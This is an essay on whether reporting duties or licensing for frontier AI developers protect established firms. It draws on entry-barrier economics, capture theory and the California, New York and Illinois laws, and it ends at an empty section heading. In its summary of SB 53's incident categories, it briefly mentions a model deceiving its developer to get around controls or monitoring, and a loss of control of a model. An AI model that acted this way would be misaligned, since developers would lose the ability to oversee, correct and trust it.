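# Do Reporting Duties for Frontier AI Developers Entrench Incumbents? A Comparison with Licensing

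## Reporting duties, licences and barriers to entry

Frontier AI regulation is the set of government rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some rules require developers to publish or file information, such as a safety plan or an incident report. Others, mostly still proposals, would require them to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Complying with either kind costs money, and researchers disagree about whether that cost protects established companies from new competitors.

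### Frontier models and how laws measure them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. Developers make them in training runs, in which thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms doing so at five to ten.

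A law aimed at these firms needs some measure of scale, and legislators have often chosen the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as multiplications, used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about four months. The measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

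The compute threshold is still a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding marks 10^26 operations as the point where models become dangerous, and that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The way compute is counted is also open to dispute, since training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and a legislature has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company than on the model, for example by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

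### From registration to licence

The mildest form of regulation is registration, in which a developer tells an authority who it is and what it is building. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, liken it to ticking a box, which lets the government know who is active and respond if problems arise. Disclosure goes further, because the information reaches the public and may cover how the developer tests its models and how it plans to address the dangers it finds. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

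Incident reporting adds a duty that lasts as long as the model is in use. Makers of medical devices in the United States must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require incident reports from frontier AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what a report must contain: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

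All of these duties depend on the developer telling the truth and on someone acting when it does not. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55% had broken federal reporting requirements, yet officials refrained from imposing penalties that could have reached thousands of dollars a day. An audit duty is meant to address this problem by having an outside body check the developer's compliance.

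A licence gives the state the most power, because the developer may not train or release its model until the authority consents, and the authority can later withdraw that consent. A vaccine maker, for example, submits its trial data and manufacturing details to the FDA, then waits for a long review and sometimes an inspection. Nuclear plants are licensed even more strictly, with a licence for each site and continuous inspection afterwards. Proposals for AI differ over whether to license training, release, or the company itself.

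A developer needs a licence if it must wait for the authority's answer before going ahead, and has a reporting duty if it may go ahead without one. A law's label is a poor guide to which of these it imposes. American pesticide "registration", for example, is in effect a licence, because the authority weighs costs and benefits in detail before it approves a product, as Guha and colleagues note.

US chemicals law shows how much this one point can matter. Before 2016, a company with a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and waited for a review period to end. If the agency had not found an unreasonable risk by then, the company could start production. The Lautenberg Act of 2016 kept the notice and the review period, which is 90 days with a possible extension of 90 more, but the agency must now make an affirmative determination before manufacturing can begin (EPA, *The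 Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, 2016). This turned a reporting duty with a waiting period into a licence, even though the same agency reviews the same kind of notice. McLean (2025) writes in *Three Years After* that many people wrongly expected little to change in practice. An agency that must reach a decision on the record, and may have to defend it in court, needs a more rigorous procedure than one that can let the review period expire.

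New York's law is closer to a licence, but it is still a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The section contains no approval step, so a developer that has filed and paid may proceed even if the regulator never replies. The regulator can ask for more information in the statement, which would make the duty heavier, but the duty would become a licence only if someone had to approve what the developer filed. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay in favour of stricter rules, complains that neither the New York law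 nor the Californian one empowers anyone to block a release.

Federal policy also stops short of licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for laboratories to share models with government evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

An audit requirement can work as part of a reporting duty or as a licence. If a developer may release its model during the audit, or after a bad audit report, the audit is a check on reporting. If the law makes a clean audit a condition of release, the auditor holds the power that a licensing authority would otherwise have.

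The test covers legal power but not the cost of compliance, which needs separate treatment. Guha and colleagues warn that a disclosure duty with extraordinary costs would work much like a licensing scheme or a ban, because few firms could afford to comply.

### Fixed costs, scaling costs and three kinds of "scaling with size"

A compliance cost is the extra spending that a rule causes. Suppose a city requires every restaurant to write a food safety plan, which costs $2,000 regardless of the restaurant's size, and to pay an inspection fee of $20 a seat. A restaurant that already had such a plan bears no compliance cost for it. For the others, the plan is a fixed cost, equal to 1% of revenue for a 20-seat bistro that takes in $200,000 a year and 0.1% for a 200-seat restaurant that takes in $2 million. The inspection fee is a scaling cost, equal to 0.2% of revenue for both.

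The large restaurant pays more for inspection ($4,000) than for its plan ($2,000), but only the plan puts the bistro at a disadvantage. The size of a cost doesn't determine how evenly it burdens large and small businesses, so reporting can be cheap and still favour big companies.

The claim that a regulatory regime "scales with size" can mean any of three things. One is that a duty applies only above a threshold, such as SB 1047's 10^26 FLOP or the line in American securities law below which "smaller reporting companies" have less to disclose. A threshold exempts every firm below it, but a developer that has just crossed it pays the same fixed cost as one ten times its size.

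The phrase can also refer to tests or fees that increase with the compute used in training. Such a scheme treats large and small firms alike as long as the bill rises in proportion to their size. New York's law has a similar but more modest provision: large frontier developers share the regulator's operating expenses pro rata, although the section does not specify in proportion to what.

Fines set as a share of training cost are meant to hurt a large developer as much as a small one. New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is a flat $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.4% of the cost of a $100 million training run. A fine of 5% of training cost would be $5 million for that run and $50 million for one that cost $1 billion. A firm that obeys the law never pays these fines, so a proposal that includes them may still impose heavy fixed costs of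 compliance.

### Bain's and Stigler's barriers to entry

Whether such costs keep new firms out depends partly on how one defines a barrier to entry, and economists have never agreed on a definition. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain counted any advantage that established sellers hold over potential entrants, as shown by their ability to keep prices persistently above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, Stigler counted only a cost of producing that entrants must bear and incumbents do not.

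A duty that costs new and established firms the same cannot be a barrier to entry on Stigler's definition, because incumbents bear the cost too, but it can be one on Bain's. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a model to show how.

One established firm faces many possible entrants. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where Q is the quantity sold and P the price. Production costs nothing, but each entrant pays an entry cost F that it cannot recover if it leaves. Each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. With N entrants, every firm earns 1/(N+2)² before entry costs, so N entrants can profit only if F is below that figure. The limit is 1/9 (about 0.11) for one entrant, 1/16 (0.0625) for two and 1/25 (0.04) for three.

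Suppose entry costs 0.05. Two firms enter, and with three sellers the price is 0.25. A new regulation then costs every firm, including the established one, a further 0.02. Entry now costs 0.07, so only one firm enters, and the price rises to 0.33. Stigler would see no barrier here, since the entrant and the established firm bear the same cost, but customers pay a third more. The established firm also gains from the regulation. Even after paying the extra 0.02, its profit rises from 0.0625 to about 0.09.

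The result depends on the numbers. If the regulation had cost 0.01, entry would have cost 0.06, both newcomers would still have entered, and the price would not have changed. An equal duty reduces competition only if some potential competitor expects so little profit from entering that the extra cost keeps it out.

The effect on entry also depends on whether a firm can recover its costs by leaving the market. Schmalensee notes that where firms can recover their fixed costs this way, newcomers can enter whenever prices are high and leave when they fall, so established firms gain no protection. A firm that closes stops paying for annual reports but cannot recover what it spent on winning a first approval. Two duties with the same total cost could therefore deter entry to different degrees.

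Schmalensee prefers Bain's approach for antitrust purposes, because the number of firms that enter in the model depends on the entrant's own cost, not on how that cost compares with what the established firm once paid. American courts have differed. In 1984 one held that the need for a large capital outlay was an important barrier, as Bain would have, and in 1986 another used Stigler's definition to find no barriers to entry in health insurance.

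A limit on the number of licences may not count as a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, repeats Stigler's example of a government that allows only 100 firms in an industry and sells the 100 licences on the open market. Anyone can buy a licence at the going price and all the firms earn a normal return, so the limit doesn't meet the definition. Carlton thinks it mangles the English language to say there is no barrier. The definition still helps identify rules that treat newcomers worse than established firms. If a law exempted models already on the market and made every later one pass a review, both Bain and Stigler could call it a barrier.

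Carlton's larger complaint is that both men considered only the long run, when the practical question is often how many years new firms will take to bring prices down. McAfee and Mialon propose a separate category, the "antitrust" barrier, for costs that delay entry. Even a licence that a newcomer is sure to get eventually could be a barrier of this kind.

Bain's definition of a barrier to entry is more useful than Stigler's for judging whether a rule leaves AI companies with fewer competitors, because a duty that falls equally on incumbents and entrants can have that effect, yet Stigler's definition would not count it as a barrier.

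### Capture, entrenchment and the three positions

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry shapes rules or influences regulators to its own advantage. Stigler also wrote the best-known theory of it. Entrenchment is an outcome in which established firms face less competition than they otherwise would. The two often appear together in policy arguments, but either can occur without the other.

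In the model above, the established firm gained from a regulation whether or not it had asked for it. Reporting duties can have a similar effect. Guha and colleagues describe a presidential order that required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Large agencies complied more easily, while small ones struggled. Agencies do not compete for customers, so the order did not entrench any of them in a market. But if a reporting duty were similarly harder for small companies to meet, it could protect larger ones without any lobbying.

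Capture can also occur without entrenchment. If the leading developers persuade a legislature to remove an audit duty from a bill, they have changed the rule in their favour, but newcomers avoid the audit too. Where the audit would have been a fixed cost, newcomers may even gain more from its removal. Evidence that large companies helped to write a law is therefore not enough to show that it protects them from competition, nor does a rise in industry concentration after a law passes establish that anyone captured it.

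The risk of entrenchment extends beyond licences. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could consolidate power among a few well-resourced companies, and adds that many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. The three main positions differ on how far these concerns apply, and to which rules.

Critics of AI regulation argue that the compliance costs of any form of regulation shut out new companies and protect established ones. Defenders of reporting duties answer that publishing safety documents and reporting incidents costs almost nothing compared with a frontier training run, while a licence can cost far more than reporting. Advocates of licensing reply that a licence does not have to favour large companies if its duties apply only above a threshold and increase with the compute a developer uses.

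## The objection that regulation protects established AI companies

In its strongest form, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one.
2. Established companies spread this cost over more revenue, so it takes a smaller share of what they earn.
3. Established companies help to write the rules, and they steer legislators towards duties that they can already meet.
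4. Rules meant for giants later reach smaller firms, because computing gets cheaper while the threshold stays where it was.
5. If the rule is a licence, officials can also delay newcomers or turn them away.
6. Regulation therefore leaves established companies with fewer competitors.

Only the point about delay and refusal is specific to licences. The other points also apply to reporting duties, although the sums may be much smaller.

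Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow extra rules, while a smaller company just getting started might find it harder. Nick Gillespie recalled the remark in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026.

California's privacy law is a fuller example. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how the state rushed its Consumer Privacy Act through in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative that a property developer was funding. Legislators relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the law. The state's own assessment still expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. The softening looks like regulatory capture that did not entrench incumbents. Dickinson makes a stronger point about the early drafts, which defined personal information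 so broadly that they threatened many small advertising firms, while large platforms could still argue that the law did not cover them.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many more models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million, the duty costs $1 million, and the price of computing halves every two years. After six years the same run costs $12.5 million, and the duty, though unchanged, has risen from 1% of the cost of the run to 8%.

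In Schmalensee's model, a rule that costs every company the same can leave the established one better off if the cost is high enough to keep a competitor out. The critics' case also depends on whether established companies would seek such a rule and whether legislators would give it to them. Economists have long studied both questions.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He noted exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although most people now associate the article with that idea.

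Stigler argued that an industry with political power prefers help that keeps newcomers out to a cash subsidy. His example was American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He explained that the industry did not ask for cash because existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner it attracted.

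Voters let this happen because each of them loses only a little from any one policy and has no good reason to study it. The industry gains a great deal and will work to replace a politician who refuses to support the policy. Stigler also expected concentrated industries to lobby more, because a few large firms can organise more easily than thousands of small ones.

His most striking evidence came from industries where a newcomer needed official approval. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut their rate of entry by 60%. The number of interstate trucking firms fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though they carried far more freight. These examples support the case against licences much more strongly than the case against reporting duties, which give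 officials no comparable power to keep newcomers out.

Stigler's study of truck weights comes closer to ordinary rule-making. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect its roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Concern for the public would explain the link with road quality, while the other two factors reflect the interests of farmers and railways. Legislators could slant a reporting duty similarly, for example by demanding records that only one kind of developer keeps.

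Stigler's article also contains evidence that should make critics more cautious. Small firms often gain influence when politicians take charge of an industry, because they have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their sales. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest. When Stigler tested his theory on the licensing of eleven occupations, more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses.

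The economist Sam Peltzman reads Stigler less absolutely. He accepts that a rule may improve health or safety and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for critics of AI regulation, because rules can entrench incumbents even when the industry has not captured the regulator.

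### How a rule can raise a company's costs and its profit

A company can weaken a competitor by raising the competitor's costs, a strategy that Salop and Scheffman (1983) drew attention to in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, this is more credible than cutting prices to drive the competitor out, can pay off in the short run, and can work even if the competitor survives. In one of the earliest examples, from 1968, a mining company agrees to higher pay across its industry. This raises its own costs too, but it may still gain an advantage if its rivals depend more on labour. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applied the idea to regulation.

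The traditional models dealt with variable costs, which rise with every unit a company sells. When a company's variable costs go up, it sells less, and its competitors gain even if it stays in business. Most of the cost of reporting, however, is fixed. A fixed cost does not change how much a company should sell, so it helps competitors only if it makes a company leave the market or keeps one from entering.

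Consider two companies that sell yearly subscriptions to AI models. If the price is P dollars, (120 − P) million people subscribe. Each subscriber costs the established company $30 a year to serve and its smaller rival $45, and each company also spends $350 million a year on research and training. Each decides how many people to serve, given how many the other serves. The established company ends up with 35 million subscribers and the rival with 20 million, at a price of $65. After paying for research and training, the established company earns $875 million a year and the rival $50 million.

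Then a new rule costs each company $60 million a year, which is 2.6% of the established company's revenue and 4.6% of the rival's. The rival would now lose $10 million a year, so it closes. The established company raises its price to $75 and gains 10 million subscribers, but another 10 million people who had subscribed to one of the two services now subscribe to neither.

| | No rule | Rule costing $10 million | Rule costing $60 million |
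|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $65 | $65 | $75 |
| Total subscribers | 55 million | 55 million | 45 million |
| Established company's profit | $875 million | $865 million | $1,615 million |
| Rival's profit | $50 million | $40 million | (closes) |

The established company makes $740 million more a year under the expensive rule and $10 million less under the cheap one. The rival can absorb up to $50 million, so any rule that costs less is just an expense for both companies. If the established company cared only about profit, it would oppose the cheap rule and lobby for the expensive one. It would also want the rule to cover its rival, since under a threshold that exempted the rival, it would pay $60 million and gain nothing.

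The example exaggerates the danger. It includes only one rival, and prices would rise much less if one of six competitors closed. It also assumes that the rival closes as soon as it loses money, but investors often fund a young company through years of losses if they expect it to grow.

A company that wanted the expensive rule would be unlikely to give the expense as its reason. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes how it might still get the rule passed. When American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because legal sellers had to close. The two groups did not need to conspire, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also helped the bootleggers.

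The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied alone. However, the theory cannot settle whether a rule is good, because a developer's profits are not evidence about whether its models are dangerous.

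### The licensing proposal of May 2023

The objection became prominent in the AI debate after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023 to regulate his own industry, partly through an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Axios reported that Microsoft soon published a similar plan, which would have required licences only for "highly capable" foundation models and used computing power to identify them until someone found a better measure.

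The campaign group Americans for Prosperity replied within the week in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. It argued that Altman could easily recommend licences because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it, while a small start-up would have a reason not to grow past the size at which the rules began to apply. The group also feared that officials would use licences to punish companies whose products they disliked, and gave the example of a chatbot from a conservative search engine. A reporting law with a threshold could discourage growth in the same way, but it would give officials less leverage over what a chatbot may say, because they would have no licence to withhold.

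Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a smaller developer, told Axios that his company was hesitant about a licence that let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut out most other developers. He was comfortable with disclosure, and said that Stability could be transparent about its models' performance, limitations and risks. Licensing was also a problem for open-source projects, because they have many contributors and no single one is in a position to hold a licence. Howard (2023) objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and might not even work.

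Two senators thought a licence could avoid these problems. Josh Hawley wanted something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails, and said that a regime only major corporations could comply with would "defeat the purpose". His version would still have been a licence if companies had to obtain it before proceeding. Richard Blumenthal said there was a way to make sure companies with fewer resources could comply, but did not explain it.

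The largest companies also disagreed. Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already regulated each sector, and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". This split is consistent with Stigler's theory, because a market leader has more to gain from a barrier than a company trying to catch up. But the split makes it harder to treat the industry as a lobby with a single aim.

The objection was common enough to draw a rebuttal by November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that some of the big companies' challengers were also asking governments to act.

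### The present critics

Some of today's critics oppose nearly all special rules for frontier AI, while others object mainly to licences or to low thresholds.

The R Street Institute belongs to the first group. It gives two reasons why AI companies might want to influence regulation. Some expect harsher rules if they stay out of it. More importantly, they face stiff competition and may turn to the state for protection. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Lawmakers know less about the technology than developers do and have to ask them for help. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits the analyst Adam Thierer with the observation that established AI companies often write regulation.

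This explains why a company might want a rule that hurts its rivals, but it does not show that any particular AI law has had that effect. R Street's alternative could also protect established companies. It would leave much of the work to insurers, standards bodies and other private organisations, which would compete to offer the most credible assurance of safety. Yet Dickinson, who is just as sceptical of new statutes, notes that dominant firms often present their own internal practices as industry standards, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. Nobody would have to follow a private body's standards, however, unless customers or insurers insisted on them.

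Dickinson would rely on the courts instead. On this view, long-standing law on fraud, contracts and injury can deal with most of what AI does, and legislators who write rules for one technology are guessing about its future. This argument counts against a reporting statute as well as a licence.

Gillespie's Reason article "The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!" argues that consumers will suffer from the current federal controls, even though Anthropic and OpenAI may dislike them too. That may be right, but a rule that leading companies dislike is weak evidence that they obtained it for their own benefit.

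David Sacks, a technology investor whom Donald Trump chose as a White House adviser on AI after the 2024 election, makes a narrower objection. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "Some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." He argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A higher threshold, or one that legislators raised over time, would address much of this objection.

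Ball also criticises fixed thresholds, but wants more oversight of frontier companies. He proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers that volunteer, and that the law protect certified developers from some lawsuits over what their customers do. His list of useful safeguards includes telling the public about a model's risks and how the developer manages them, which is roughly what a disclosure law requires. So not everyone who worries about entrenchment opposes reporting duties.

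### How much the risk of capture should count

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, the most direct treatment of the subject, the philosopher Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson takes three reasons for this potential from Metcalf: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf also describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and examines several proposals for reducing the risk.

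Those reasons apply less to reporting duties than to licensing. A licensing authority repeatedly judges individual companies, and a captured authority could approve the companies it favours and delay the others. A reporting duty leaves less room for capture, though a company could still influence the threshold, the contents of the form, or the choice of whom to investigate.

Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examines 100 articles and counts 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture, many of them involving the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Since capture can also produce a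 decision not to regulate, the risk of capture is not by itself a reason to make that decision.

Protecting established companies is still a drawback of regulation, and supporters of regulation generally admit this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in a comment on the essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He complained that the essay failed to engage with the case for regulating AI to prevent an existential catastrophe. He said that proponents of that case already know regulation often stifles progress or ends in capture, but think the danger justifies regulating anyway.

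In the example of the two subscription companies, the $60 million rule costs customers $500 million a year. The 45 million who still subscribe pay $10 more each, and another 10 million give up a service that was worth an average of $5 more to them than they paid. Customers would still be better off with the rule if it prevented accidents that would have cost them $800 million a year, even though it also enriched the established company, but they would be worse off if it prevented only $200 million worth. If a $10 million rule could prevent the same accidents, customers would get the same safety at the lower price, because the rival would still be in business.

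## The case for reporting duties as the cheaper rule

Defenders of reporting duties think a cheap and useful rule already exists. Their main example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" under this law and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has several more.

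### What every frontier developer must do under SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts a model. The wording appears to exclude a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to be covered.

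A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear in an ordinary product announcement. A developer may also put it in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already issue with a new model.

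The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

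Few events count as critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
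- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not fit the first category.

Every frontier developer has two more duties. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also must not silence or punish an employee who warns the authorities or a responsible manager about such a risk. This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group.

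### What large developers must do as well

The biggest extra duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

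A large developer's transparency report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the concerns with its officers and directors every quarter.

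The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under it for publishing a report late. Because the maximum is the same for every large developer, one violation could cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion.

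### The New York and Illinois laws

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in December 2025 to follow California's SB 53 more closely. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and require frameworks to cover the same ten topics. But the RAISE Act exempts universities' academic research and has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which drew nearly unanimous support in the legislature, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

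| Law | In force from | Distinctive duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
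| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Independent audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028 |

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company might have to report before it finishes investigating. The Illinois audit adds an outside firm's fee every year, but it need not delay a release because it isn't tied to each new model.

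### Why reporting should cost little

The first reason is that developers don't have to wait for an official's approval. Under SB 53 a developer can publish its transparency report and release the model on the same day. A large developer may still have to wait for its own safety review, because it must explain in its framework how it reviews test results before release, and it must by law follow that framework. But the company decides how long the review takes and can change it if it is slower than necessary.

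Defenders also point out that the leading developers already do most of what the law requires, so complying costs them little extra. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major companies had voluntarily made it an industry practice to write and publish safety frameworks.

A newcomer has no such head start. Suppose it takes ten people to write a framework and carry it out. An established developer that already employs eight of them needs to hire two, while a newcomer has to hire all ten. Both companies then have the same running costs, so the duty would not be a barrier to entry on Stigler's definition. But the law has added five times as much to the newcomer's costs as to the established company's, which is the sort of change critics worry about.

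This disadvantage is less serious than it looks, because a newcomer does not have to publish a framework until its revenue passes $500 million, when ten salaries are a small expense. It can also borrow from the frameworks that its competitors have had to publish. A large company that had neglected its reporting would have to catch up too, and SB 53 was partly a response to developers whose voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

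The law adds some cost even for a company that already has a framework, because it turns a voluntary promise into one that the attorney general can enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). A company that expects such complaints has reason to have lawyers check each sentence of its framework, and perhaps to promise less.

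Small companies are exempt from SB 53 if they train below 10^26 FLOP. A company above that line but below $500 million in revenue has light duties. It must disclose seven basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the two thresholds largely achieve this for now, though they may not as computing gets cheaper.

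Disclosure could also harm developers by giving valuable information to competitors. SB 53 therefore lets them redact trade secrets, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even then the reports may contain redactions.

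The right to redact may matter even more to a new company, whose main asset could be a single unpublished method. But the more an established developer redacts, the less newcomers can learn from its published documents about how to comply, and the less the public learns about the risk.

The last part of the argument is that a company can use one set of documents in several states. California and New York require almost the same framework. Gluck notes that a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic in one state and how it "handles" each topic in the other, a difference that may have no practical effect. Their incident reports have the same four fields. SB 53 also overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a developer won't face different rules in each Californian city. And it lets California accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the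 federal rules are at least as strict.

The saving is only partial. A developer that operates in both California and New York has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, file a disclosure statement there that California does not require, and run a whistleblower channel that New York does not require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom to cover. Each difference adds a fixed cost because someone has to read the new law and work out what has changed.

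Together, these points make a good case that SB 53 is cheap for the companies it covers now, but a weaker one that all reporting laws are cheap. The savings come from particular choices, such as its revenue threshold and its acceptance of system cards, and another legislature could choose differently.

### The California Report on proportionate duties

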